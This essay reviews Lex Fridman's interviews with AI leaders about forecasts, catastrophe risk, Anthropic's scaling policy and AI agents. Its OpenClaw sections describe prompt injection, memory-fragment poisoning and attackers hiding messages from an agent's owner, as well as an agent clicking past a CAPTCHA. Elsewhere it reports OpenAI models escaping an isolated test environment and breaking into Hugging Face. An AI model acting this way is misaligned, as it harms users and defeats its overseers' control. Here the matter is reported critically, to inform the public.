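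Amodei was slightly too optimistic about AI's progress in programming. Claude could then complete about half the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, up from about 3% for the best model at the start of the year. He expected about 90% within another year. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 81% in November 2025, and Anthropic reported a score above 90% in April 2026. His forecast about Anthropic's business was less accurate. He said the company was not eager to compete with customers who built programming tools on Claude, and perhaps never would, but three months later it released Claude Code, which competes with them.

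Amodei estimated that leading companies were spending roughly $1 billion on computing per model. He expected that to rise to a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026, with ambitions for $100 billion clusters by 2027. Ambitions of that size came sooner, in January 2025, when OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years, though at many sites. Companies seldom publish what one model costs, so his other figures are hard to check.

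Amodei has since described a limit on spending that he hardly touched on with Fridman. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's annual revenue had been growing tenfold each year and was running at about $10 billion. Two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion, but the company must order data centres one to two years ahead. If it ordered $1 trillion of computing and revenue grew only fivefold a year, revenue would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. Amodei said that "there's no hedge on Earth" that could prevent bankruptcy if he bought that much computing and revenue fell short. He may therefore have to limit spending even if he is right about the technology.

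It is too early to judge the main forecast. As of December 2026, the leading models meet parts of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, particularly in mathematics and programming, but nobody has shown that one model outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. According to the podcast's description of that episode, *Dario Amodei*, he expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, which fits the mild delay he told Fridman was most likely.

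### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic kept its promise on ASL-3, but on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, it amended the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. On the day of the release, a critic pointed out in the post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the plans of Anthropic and its competitors were still voluntary.

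By February 2026 the policy's next threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to make a detailed case against the danger of misaligned goals. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

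Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The company now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what others do separately from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes safety goals that it calls nonbinding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. ASL-4 and ASL-5 had remained largely undefined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has its notes on safety levels in an appendix.

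Anthropic gave three reasons: its tests had not produced clear enough evidence to persuade others to act, politics had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible". If Anthropic had kept the old promise, it might have had to stop training while its competitors continued.

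In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who developed the idea of such policies with the testing group METR in 2023 defended the rewrite. He said the first goal was to force developers to work urgently on reducing risks. Anthropic can claim some success there, because the old policy pushed it to build better filters against biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, which supports Amodei's point about a race to the top.

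That race can also lower standards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed the new reports, though they rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to admit limits than to leave in place promises it would not keep, but feared that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. It has also clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, which is much weaker than a promise not to train a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

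## Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai on the probability of catastrophe

Fridman never asked Amodei for his p(doom), but in the summer of 2025 he asked two Google leaders for theirs, and neither gave a number. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, appeared in episode 471 on 5 June (PPC Land, 2025). Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and had shared a Nobel Prize the year before for predicting protein structures, appeared in episode 475 on 23 July (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Demis Hassabis*, 2025).

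### Pichai's "self-modulating" risk

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman defined p(doom) as the probability that AGI and then superintelligence destroy human civilisation, called it a "ridiculous concept", and put his own at about 10%. Pichai replied that people had to work very hard on AI's risks. Drawing on his own job, he said a leader who aligns everyone's incentives can get a large organisation to achieve almost anything. Humanity is much harder to organise, he said, but if p(doom) were really high, everyone would at some point want to lower it and would make more progress. He called this the "self-modulating aspect" of the danger.

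Pichai concluded that he was optimistic, that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", and that he had a lot of faith in humanity. The transcript contains two versions of this remark, which nearly contradict each other. In the preview at the start of the episode, he says he is optimistic, "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He probably broke off one sentence and began another. The high-risk version makes more sense because he went on to say "but I have a lot of faith in humanity", and he would have had no reason to add that reassurance if he thought the risk was low.

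Pichai thinks the risk is high if people make no special effort, but low enough for optimism after they respond. Fridman did not ask him for a figure for either probability.

### Would danger make people cooperate?

Suppose the risk without a special effort is r. Let q be the chance that people recognise the danger and agree to act in time, and s the share of the risk that their action then removes. The remaining risk is

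r × (1 − q × s)

If the risk of catastrophe is 50% without a response, and people have a 90% chance of acting in time and a 90% chance of succeeding if they do, the remaining risk is 9.5%, close to Fridman's own figure. If the chance of acting in time is only 50%, the remaining risk is 27.5%. Pichai's optimism holds only if people are both very likely to respond and very likely to succeed when they do.

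Climate change is a discouraging precedent for global cooperation on AI. In his earlier episode, *Demis Hassabis* (2022), Hassabis said that "we can't seem to get our act together globally" to cooperate on climate change, according to a machine-made transcript. Governments' 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer is more encouraging. But industry could replace those chemicals fairly cheaply, whereas a country or company that slows down on AI may give up a great deal of money and power.

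Pichai's comparison with a company also leaves out the fact that a company has someone in charge. Later in the interview he explained that when colleagues disagree, he hears them out, decides, and asks them to "disagree and commit". Nobody can make such decisions for all the world's governments and AI companies. Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy would add that the danger may not become obvious until it is too late to act.

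Warnings from inside the industry have not had the effect Pichai expects. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, Musk's of up to 20%, and Amodei's of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Most people would call those risks high, yet the companies are still competing. When Hubinger of Anthropic raised the alarm in September 2026, many people treated his post as a blunder or as marketing before the company's stock market listing. The public has a reason to discount such warnings because the people best placed to give them also have something to sell.

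Pichai's argument may weaken the response it depends on. If the head of Google says he is optimistic because other people will become alarmed, his listeners have less reason to be alarmed.

### Fridman's own estimate

Fridman told Pichai that this was "really, really, well put" and agreed that people come together as a threat becomes more concrete. He had said much the same to Yampolskiy. He then proposed comparing p(doom) with and without AI, because AI might save civilisation from other threats. Pichai called the point insightful. The exchange lasted a little over three minutes.

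The comparison is reasonable, but if AI has a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, building it can reduce the total risk only if the other dangers add up to more than 10%, even assuming AI removes all of them. Fridman gave no estimate of those dangers. Comparing AI only with no AI also leaves out the option of building it more slowly.

Fridman did not give a time period or any reasons for his 10% estimate of the chance that AI would end civilisation. The figure is in the middle of the range he had attributed to AI engineers a year earlier and far below Yampolskiy's near-certainty, but it is remarkable for someone so hopeful about technology. Pichai's company was building AI, yet Fridman did not ask him what Google would do if its own tests showed the danger growing. Google DeepMind had published a policy on this in 2024, the Frontier Safety Framework, but it came up in neither interview.

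### How the press reported Pichai's answer

Windows Central reported in a headline that Pichai called the probability of AI causing existential doom "pretty high" but was banking on humanity to rally against "the imminent catastrophe". The headline conveyed his faith in humanity, but he had not said that a catastrophe was imminent. It also presented his view of the risk before people respond as his overall forecast. The article quotes him, via Axios, with an ellipsis just before "the underlying risk", where he seems to have changed course mid-sentence.

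The Argentine newspaper El Cronista went further, with a headline claiming that Google's chief executive had confessed that AI will destroy civilisation, followed by a remark about a high risk and a "but". The article was more accurate, noting that Pichai had given no figure and that the 10% was Fridman's. PPC Land, which covers the marketing industry, put the "self-modulating" theory in its headline and the high risk in its text. Its coverage was the fairest of the three, although it called the theory a "safety mechanism", which wrongly suggests something engineered rather than a hope about how people will behave.

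### Why Hassabis refused to give a number

Fridman asked Hassabis for the probability that human civilisation "destroys itself". That would include a nuclear war in which AI played no part, so a figure from Hassabis would not have been comparable with one from Pichai. Fridman didn't mention his own 10% estimate this time.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said he had no p(doom) number because a number would imply "a level of precision that is not there". He called the risk "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible", which he found sobering. He said nobody knows how capable AI will become, how fast it will improve or how easy it will be to control. With so much to gain and lose, he favoured "cautious optimism" and research to define the risks more precisely. He thought this research probably needed ten times the current effort.

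An hour earlier, though, Hassabis had put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% and called it "50/50" whether AGI would need new breakthroughs. He has a better basis for forecasting AGI, since researchers can measure progress towards it and nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. But he could still have given a rough range for catastrophe instead of "non-negligible", which is hardly more informative than Altman's "some chance".

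Fridman called the probability of catastrophe a "ridiculous question", which made it easy for Hassabis to refuse to give a number. Fridman didn't ask for a range, or ask how much Google DeepMind spent on safety, although Hassabis had told him that about half its resources went to new ideas and the rest to scaling existing methods. Hassabis was one of the few people who could have increased the safety effort himself.

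### Bad actors and autonomous systems

Fridman then asked whether Hassabis worried more about people misusing AI or about AI itself. Hassabis said the two dangers operate over different timescales and are equally important. He strongly favours open science, and Google DeepMind had released AlphaFold, its protein-folding system, for anyone to use. But he had not heard a clear way to keep powerful systems from criminals and rogue states while giving everyone else access. He said AI might provide early warning of a biological or nuclear attack, but only if the AI was reliable.

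Pichai had sounded more relaxed about access. Fridman praised Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best model at the time, for being "a lot less careful, in a good sense", and Pichai replied that users want "as much access to the raw model as possible". They were discussing violent episodes in history, where extra caution is mostly unhelpful, but Fridman could still have asked both men where Google would limit that access.

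Hassabis described the second danger in one sentence, as the problem of keeping increasingly autonomous systems within their guardrails and under human control. Fridman said he tended to worry more about bad actors and asked how to reduce their number, so Hassabis never explained how Google DeepMind planned to control them.

Hassabis and Fridman discussed AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes programs and an evolutionary search develops the best ones. Hassabis said people still made various decisions in the process. He thought a system might eventually improve itself without them, but was "not sure it's even desirable", because it could lead to a hard, or very fast, takeoff. Fridman suggested that the improvements might slow down as they accumulated, but did not ask whether Google would hold back from building such a system. Pichai had told him that AI was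 capable of "recursively self-improving" and that he hoped humans would stay in the loop, and Fridman had not pursued that either.

### A CERN for AI

When Fridman asked whether governments might start a Manhattan Project for AI, Hassabis said that would be very dangerous. He hoped for something more like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many countries fund. The best researchers would "carefully complete the final steps" there before anyone deployed the result. He also thought safety might require China and the United States to agree on some basic standards. He admitted that the political climate made this difficult, and said that researchers and the heads of the labs should at least stay in touch.

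Rival countries share expensive research at CERN, but particle physics offers its funders little profit or military advantage, so they give up little by sharing it. AI companies and governments would have to give up much more. Hassabis was in a commercial race, which he described as "unbelievably competitive". When Fridman asked for the probability that Google DeepMind would win, he said winning was the wrong way to look at it, though he soon pointed out that Meta was not at the frontier. Fridman suggested that Hassabis and Musk build trust by making a video game together. It would have been more useful to ask what Google would give up for a CERN-like project.

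### When AGI arrives, and how to recognise it

Fridman said Hassabis had estimated that AGI would arrive by 2030, and Hassabis corrected him, putting the chance at 50%. Pichai had expected AGI slightly after 2030, which is compatible with Hassabis's estimate. Pichai thought the label mattered little because progress would be dramatic by then either way, and he described current systems as "artificial jagged intelligence", brilliant at some tasks and poor at others that seem easy.

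Hassabis set a high bar for AGI, requiring a system to match all the cognitive functions of the human brain without uneven performance. He proposed testing it on tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then giving a few hundred of the world's leading experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw. Fridman objected that experts would soon take the system's strengths for granted and focus on one weakness, and that people have obvious weaknesses too. He asked whether a single astonishing achievement might be more convincing.

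Hassabis agreed that he would look for such achievements too. One test would be whether a system trained only on text written up to 1900 could come up with relativity, as Einstein did. Another would be whether an AI system could invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. These are demanding tests of originality, but the first would be hard to run fairly. Researchers would have far less training text than they use now, and any later physics that slipped in could reveal the answer.

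### Learning the patterns in nature

Part of Hassabis's confidence in AI comes from a conjecture in his Nobel lecture that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model any pattern in nature. A classical algorithm runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. Roughly, it is efficient if the computation it needs grows as a power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³, rather than exponentially.

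Hassabis gave the example of proteins, which he said have around 10^300 possible structures. A computer checking 10^24 of them every second would need 10^276 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Yet proteins fold in milliseconds. Hassabis argues that natural things have structure because evolution or some other process has selected the stable ones, including the shapes of mountains and the orbits of planets. A neural network can learn that structure and use it to search only the promising possibilities. He doubts this works where there may be no pattern to learn, as in factorising large numbers, and thinks some chaotic systems could also be difficult.

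AlphaFold is strong evidence that the method works for one very hard natural problem, but a few successes cannot establish a conjecture about all of nature. Hassabis also cited Veo 3, Google's video generator, which had learned from videos how liquids and light behave. He had once thought an AI would have to act in the world to learn such things. The year before, LeCun had told Fridman that his own team's attempts to learn about the world by predicting video had failed.

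The conjecture matters for both dangers Hassabis named. If ordinary computers can model most of biology, they can help people design drugs and help bad actors design pathogens. The more AI can learn this way, the more capable an autonomous system could become. Fridman treated the idea as a question about physics and computation, and did not connect it with catastrophe when he reached the topic of p(doom) almost two hours later.

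### What changed after 2022

Hassabis named the same two dangers in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said that bad, naive or crazy actors might misuse AI, and that AI might eventually have "its own agency". But he took a very different view of deployment, saying that large language models were "not ready" for deployment at scale because researchers did not understand them well enough. He wanted careful, controlled tests instead of live experiments on the public, since a powerful system could do a lot of harm before anyone fixed it.

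By 2025 Google had put such models into products with billions of users, and Hassabis spoke proudly of "relentless shipping". He now saw a benefit in letting ordinary people try advanced AI. He also thought that work on the risks needed ten times more effort, so the research he had wanted done first was probably incomplete, though he may have concluded that three years of progress had made the models ready. Competition is a likely reason for his change of position. Fridman had heard both positions and did not ask Hassabis why he had changed his mind.

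### What Google's leaders have said since

At the World Economic Forum in early 2026, the moderator Zanny Minton Beddoes reminded Hassabis that he had estimated a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to a transcript reposted by Versolexis. On the Forum's own podcast, he said the world after AGI would be "uncharted territory".

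Hassabis sounded more urgent in May. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that he placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity" and thought AGI could arrive in four years or sooner. His estimate was still about 2030, but he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical approach. He called AI agents a "practice run" for AGI. Both this idea and Altman's case for early releases depend on people surviving the early mistakes.

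Pichai still relies on people adapting. In December 2025 he said that "we will have to work through societal disruption" (Burleigh, 2025, *As AI wipes jobs*). He was talking about jobs, where individuals can at least retrain. They can do much less about an AI system that escapes human control. Dealing with that is mainly up to the companies that build such systems and the governments that regulate them.

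Google DeepMind's public estimate of extinction risk had become no more precise by August 2026. Lila Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the odds were "not zero". Like Hassabis, she had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

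## Jensen Huang and Peter Steinberger on AGI and AI agents

Hassabis calls AI agents a practice run for AGI. In early 2026 Fridman interviewed two people who stood to gain as agents spread. Peter Steinberger, the programmer who created the free AI agent OpenClaw, appeared in episode 491 on 12 February. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, appeared in episode 494 on 23 March and said AGI had already arrived.

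### What OpenClaw could do on a user's machine

OpenClaw is a program that connects a language model to the user's computer. The user sends a request through an ordinary chat app, and the model chooses a first step, such as opening a file, running a command or loading a web page. OpenClaw carries it out and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. People used it to send emails, summarise their inboxes, manage calendars and check in for flights, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. It interrupted them only when it needed a password or payment details, and one user planned to give it a prepaid card with a $100 limit.

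Steinberger had spent 13 years building a PDF software company, but he built the first version of OpenClaw in an hour, according to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026). In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he says he watched his agent "happily click the 'I'm not a robot' button". He told the story with obvious pleasure, but websites use such buttons to keep automated programs out, so his agent had got past somebody else's safeguard. He also says he made the agent aware of its source code and how it runs, which helps it modify itself.

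### The security warnings

On the day of the episode, Fortune (2026) published two security experts' concerns that OpenClaw could leak data, carry out commands its owner never intended, or come under an attacker's control. An attacker can take control through methods such as prompt injection, which hides instructions in an email or web page that the model then follows as if they came from its owner. Ben Seri of Zafran Security said of OpenClaw, "The only rule is that it has no rules", and thought this freedom was part of its appeal.

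Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes a slower attack that exploits the agent's long-term memory. An attacker can plant several fragments that each look harmless, and the agent may later combine them into a working instruction. A filter that checks each message separately would miss this. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and so benefits from alarm, but the attack is plausible for any agent that remembers what strangers send it.

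Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March on experiments by a researcher named O'Reilly, who showed how easily an attacker could spread malicious software through ClawHub, a public collection of "skills" that extend OpenClaw. An intruder could also hide messages from the owner or change the agent's replies before the owner saw them, so the owner might not notice that anything was wrong.

Fridman gave security its own chapter of just under nine minutes, according to the timestamps in Lex Fridman Podcast's *#491*. The next four chapters, on programming with agents, together last almost 70 minutes. Fridman also programs with agents, so he could discuss tools and working habits with Steinberger as a fellow user. That made the episode useful to programmers, but both men discussed agents from the perspective of people who own them.

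None of the chapter titles mentions harm to people who never installed OpenClaw. If an attacker takes over an agent and uses it to defraud everyone in its owner's address book, somebody has to bear the loss, whether the owner, the author of the malicious skill, the company behind the model, or Steinberger, who gave the program away. Steinberger had just released the tool, so the interview was a good place to ask who that should be.

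A 17-minute chapter of Steinberger's episode covers offers he received from OpenAI and Meta. *Peter Steinberger on Lex Fridman*, a blog post by VibecodedThis, describes him as indifferent to the money because he had already sold a company and found that wealth left him empty. OpenAI hired him three days after the episode, according to *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026). Altman said that OpenClaw would continue as an open-source project under a foundation.

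### Nvidia's two permissions out of three

Fridman raised OpenClaw's security again with Huang, who said Nvidia had sent experts to work on it. They had produced a tool called OpenShell, which OpenClaw had already adopted. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang explains that an agent can access sensitive information, run code and communicate with the outside world, and that Nvidia's system allows any two of these at a time but not all three. Companies can then restrict those two further with their own access rules.

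The principle is easy to understand and would stop some attacks. But each pair still leaves a hijacked agent with ways to do damage:

| Permissions allowed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Sensitive information and running code | The agent deletes or corrupts its owner's files. |
| Sensitive information and outside communication | The agent emails a secret to the attacker. |
| Running code and outside communication | The agent attacks other people's computers. |

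The second pair is the most awkward, because an assistant that reads and answers email needs both permissions. Its security therefore depends largely on the extra access rules. Fridman has the technical background to see this, but he didn't ask which permission an OpenClaw user should give up. He said of NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of the software, "It makes sure that it's secure," and moved on to what might slow the growth of AI. That was a stronger assurance than Huang's, which was only that Nvidia would try its best.

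### "I think we've achieved AGI"

The AGI chapter of Lex Fridman Podcast *#494* starts at 2:01:18 in the audio version and lasts just over two minutes. Fridman offered Huang what he called a perhaps ridiculous definition of AGI: an AI system that could "essentially do your job", meaning start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion. He asked whether this was five, ten, 15 or 20 years away. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

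Fridman then asked whether an AI system could run such a company. Huang called it "possible", which is weaker than "achieved". He pointed out that Fridman had said a billion but "you didn't say forever". In Huang's example, an agent might create a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use, and the business might close soon afterwards. The transcript has "a Claude" creating this app, but Huang probably said "claw", his word for agents like OpenClaw.

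Three billion people paying 50 cents each would bring in $1.5 billion, so the arithmetic is right. But Fridman had asked about a company worth a billion dollars, and few investors would pay that for a business about to close. Huang had also dropped the requirement to grow and run the company. He then said the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were "zero percent". Building Nvidia was Huang's job, so his answer was no on the first part of Fridman's definition.

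Huang's example also says little about the ability of any one agent. Suppose each agent has a one in 100,000 chance of creating a hit. If 100,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

Any given agent was almost certain to fail, but somebody would probably own a very profitable one. Huang said he could not have predicted which early websites would succeed. One profitable agent would not show that AI can do most intellectual work as well as people.

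Fridman's one follow-up question was good because it led Huang to explain how limited his claim was. But Fridman then only remarked that the statement would get a lot of people excited. He could have asked for an example of an agent that had built such a business, or whether Huang still thought "achieved" was the right word.

### How others answered the claim

Field noted just below the headline of *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'I think we've achieved AGI'* that Huang then seemed to take the claim back slightly. Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'* instead reported that AI could now do Huang's job and run a multi-trillion-dollar company, which is almost exactly what he had ruled out.

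Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, contrasted Huang's statement with recent research papers that concluded nobody had reached AGI and proposed new ways to measure it. AI systems in early 2026 would also have failed Hassabis's much broader test. Most of the dispute was therefore about what "AGI" means. Fridman had given Huang an unusual definition, and many people read Huang's answer in headlines without having heard that definition.

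Huang also had a commercial reason to be excited about agents. He told Fridman that AI now improves through initial training, further training, longer thinking before an answer, and agents that create teams of other agents. All four need computing power, and Huang concluded that intelligence will scale with "one thing, and that's compute", which Nvidia sells. He called OpenClaw "the iPhone of tokens" and thought Nvidia could soon reach $3 trillion in revenue.

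### What Fridman's technical questions brought out

Fridman's best questions were about engineering. He asked how Nvidia can design hardware for AI methods that do not exist yet, and Huang explained that new model designs appear about every six months while new hardware takes about three years. Nvidia therefore builds its own models, talks to every AI company and keeps its chips flexible.

When Fridman asked about electricity, Huang said that power grids have to cope with a few days of extreme weather and run at perhaps 60% of their peak the rest of the time. He proposed that data centres use the spare capacity, which would require their customers to accept slower service on those few days. He thought the customers' chief executives probably didn't know that their contracts demanded near-perfect uptime.

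Fridman spent some of the interview praising Nvidia, which he called one of the greatest companies in the history of human civilisation. He asked about suppliers such as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and Huang said he wasn't worried because they had told him what they would do and he believed them. Amodei had warned Fridman in 2024 that a war could cut off chips from Taiwan, but Fridman didn't raise that with Huang.

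### Jobs and the radiologists

Huang brought up jobs himself. He said a job's purpose lasts while its tasks change. His main example was radiology. AI researchers had predicted that computers would replace radiologists, and by about 2020 computers had become better than people at reading scans. Yet the number of radiologists grew, because faster scanning let hospitals treat more patients. Huang said the false alarm had done harm by frightening people away from a profession that now has a shortage.

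The radiology example is a fair warning about confident forecasts, but it is a favourable case because patients needed more scans than doctors could read, and reading scans was only part of the job. Huang acknowledged that people whose entire job is the task being automated are very likely to face disruption, but Fridman did not ask how many people are in that position.

Huang also predicted that the number of programmers would rise from 30 million to perhaps a billion, counting anyone who can tell a computer what to build. As with AGI, the forecast depends on the definition. A carpenter who designs a kitchen with AI may benefit a great deal without creating work for a professional programmer. Fridman spoke at length about the pain of losing a job and said he did not know what to do about it, and Huang advised people to learn to use AI.

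### China without the export controls

Fridman asked Huang why China had produced so many successful technology companies. Huang said that about half the world's AI researchers are Chinese and most of them still live in China. He added that cities and provinces compete fiercely, and that engineers share knowledge with former classmates at rival firms, so they lose little by publishing their work. He called China "the fastest innovating country in the world today".

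These are informed observations, but Nvidia also wanted to sell chips in China, and the US government restricted which ones it could export. Later in the interview, Huang said Nvidia's technological lead was important to American national security. Fridman could have asked how he reconciled that with selling advanced chips to the country's main rival. Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, from the same year, covered chip sales to China and Huang's frustration with the influence of "doomers" in Washington.

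### The missing question about catastrophe

Fridman had told Pichai that he put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at about 10%, but he did not mention this figure to Huang or ask him about catastrophe or misuse. Huang gave him an opening when he explained how he sleeps at night, saying that whenever he thought something could put anybody in harm's way, he told someone who could act on it. Fridman next asked about Huang's psychological low points.

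Six months later, on the All-In podcast, Huang dismissed a 10% risk of extinction from AI as made up, according to 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026), a Chinese account of the conversation. He wanted engineers to find the causes of actual accidents, and outside assessors to check AI labs much as auditors check accounts. He and Fridman evidently disagreed about the size of the risk, and it would have been worth hearing them argue about it.

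That September, Huang told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that labs should not ship models they cannot control, and called Geoffrey Hinton's warnings irresponsible (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). A fuller Chinese report by 董, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, gives his reasoning. He regards AI as software with an assigned objective and no will of its own, which engineers can make safe by isolating and testing it. He said Nvidia spends 80% of its research effort on verification, while AI labs spend about 80% on making models more capable and should gradually reverse that balance.

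Huang's demand for more testing is sensible, and it would cost his customers money. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from an isolated test environment, so neither withholding a product nor isolating it was enough to prevent the break-in. The comparison with chips is also imperfect, because engineers can check a chip against a detailed specification, but nobody has one for everything a general-purpose model might do.

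Huang also told Klein that Nvidia would not supply computing power to systems that humans had no part in evaluating. Fridman could have asked about that promise in March, when Huang said that Nvidia does not run clouds and that other companies build its technology into theirs. It is hard to see how Nvidia would know what every customer was running.

### Ninety minutes in Taiwan

At the end of the March interview, Huang and Fridman talked about meeting at Computex, a computer trade show in Taiwan. They filmed a 90-minute video there in June, which Fridman released on 13 October. They toured the show, walked through night markets and ate together while discussing the chip industry, according to 三立新聞網's *黃仁勳憶30年前「台積電沒人理」！張忠謀電話改命運 馬斯克轉發讚爆*.

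华尔街见闻's *黄仁勋谈中国 AI 公司* prints long extracts. Fridman thanks Huang for suggesting the trip, calls it the honour of his life, and says Huang's warmth makes him feel undeserving. Huang recalls his excitement when TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, phoned him after the company had not answered his calls. He admits he is nervous every time he speaks in public. He also says a severe shortage of computing power is forcing Chinese AI companies to design more efficient systems. That may be true, but the claim also serves Nvidia's interest in selling chips to those companies.

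Fridman travelled with Huang at Huang's suggestion, to an event where Huang was the star and was promoting his products. An interviewer who has just thanked his guest for the honour of a lifetime will find it harder to ask him about export controls. Travelling with a guest, as reporters do with politicians, can still produce good material, and the story about Chang is probably better over dinner than in a studio.

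Nvidia's commercial interest in China was reason enough to question Huang in March about his public statements on the country.

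## Is the questioning too soft? The criticism and the defence

Critics who call Fridman a soft interviewer have in mind moments like his thanking Huang on camera for the honour of his life. They make four criticisms: Fridman asks too few follow-up questions, executives choose his show to avoid reporters, he is too close to some guests, and his guest list is skewed. Each criticism needs its own evidence, because a host can like a guest and still ask a hard question.

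### Most of the criticism concerns politics

The fullest critique is CJR's December 2025 profile, which calls Fridman's style "anti-journalistic". Nearly all its examples are political. When Trump called Kamala Harris a communist, Fridman said many listeners would disagree. Trump called her a Marxist instead, and the conversation moved on. Fridman said nothing when Netanyahu defended Israeli settlements in the West Bank, and he nodded along when Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the CIA was the world's biggest funder of journalism. The profile contains little about AI, and the one exchange it describes with an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, is about sleep.

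The media scholars in the profile talk mainly about podcasts in general. Victor Pickard of the University of Pennsylvania doubts that hosts who let guests say whatever they like follow journalistic norms, and asks how the public can still get reliable information. Jeremy Morris of the University of Wisconsin–Madison points out that podcasters' only duty is to make something their audience enjoys. Amy Ross Arguedas of the Reuters Institute worries that algorithms may reward sensational and partisan shows, though that worry hardly applies to an hour with Chris Olah on the insides of neural networks. Siobhan McHugh, who studies podcasts at the University of Wollongong in Australia, criticises Fridman directly and calls his interviews "glorified PR".

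Current Affairs' *Rise of the Idiot Interviewer* criticizes Fridman's interview with Trump. Fridman brought up Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, and let Trump disown it without asking about anything in it. He also asked how to avoid a war with China. Trump said he had an idea but could not reveal it, and Fridman replied, "Right." The article ends with a plea for podcasters to stick to what they know, which in Fridman's case is machine learning.

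One of Fridman's harshest critics thinks AI is the subject he should cover. But the article's main argument applies to interviews with AI executives too: an interviewer has to bring the facts, because powerful people are good at evasion and an audience cannot weigh counterarguments it never hears. Altman and Amodei spent much of their conversations with Fridman on corporate control and regulation, where knowing how a neural network works is of limited help.

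Nathan J. Robinson, who edits Current Affairs, told CJR that hosts have a moral responsibility to challenge falsehoods because listeners may not recognise propaganda. But in a 2023 article, he wrote that Fridman was not an ideologue and seemed sincere in wanting to understand people.

The technology and business press has focused on access. Business Insider called the podcast a "safe space for the anti-woke tech elite" in 2023. The Verge called Fridman a "softball interviewer" the same year, in an article about Jeff Bezos's rocket company. In a 2024 Bloomberg article excerpted by Talking Biz News, Ellen Huet describes technology companies trying to "go direct", or reach the public without traditional media, and names Altman among the executives who use podcasts. These articles help explain why executives like the show, but they don't show how well Fridman questions them about AI.

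### What Fridman asked and what he left out

The AI interviews support a narrower complaint than the Trump interview does. The table takes one important claim from each of nine guests.

| Guest | Claim | Follow-up | Question not asked | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Musk, 2019** | Human intervention would soon make Teslas less safe. | Might monitoring the driver still help? | What crash data support the forecast? | The forecast failed. |
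| **Yudkowsky, 2023** | The first critical attempt at alignment has to work. | Won't people learn from weaker systems? | Is evolution a good guide to how training shapes goals? | Untested, since no AI system has been able to defeat humanity. |
| **LeCun, 2024** | Engineers will build guardrails into human-level AI. | Could the guardrails have unintended effects? | What if companies first build agents out of language models? | They did, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. |
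| **Altman, 2024** | Losing control of AGI was not his top worry. | Why not, and could he be surprised? | What evidence would make it his top worry again? | OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in 2026. |
| **Yampolskiy, 2024** | Nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. | Where are the examples of serious damage? | How high is the risk in any one year? | Untested. The 2026 break-in did damage but killed nobody. |
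| **Amodei, 2024** | Anthropic would tighten its safeguards before a model became dangerous. | Could a model learn to defeat the inspections? | Would Anthropic stop if its competitors carried on? | It tightened them in 2025, then weakened the promise in 2026. |
| **Pichai, 2025** | The risk is high, but people will respond to it. | None that tested the claim. | What would Google do if its own tests showed growing danger? | The companies are still competing. |
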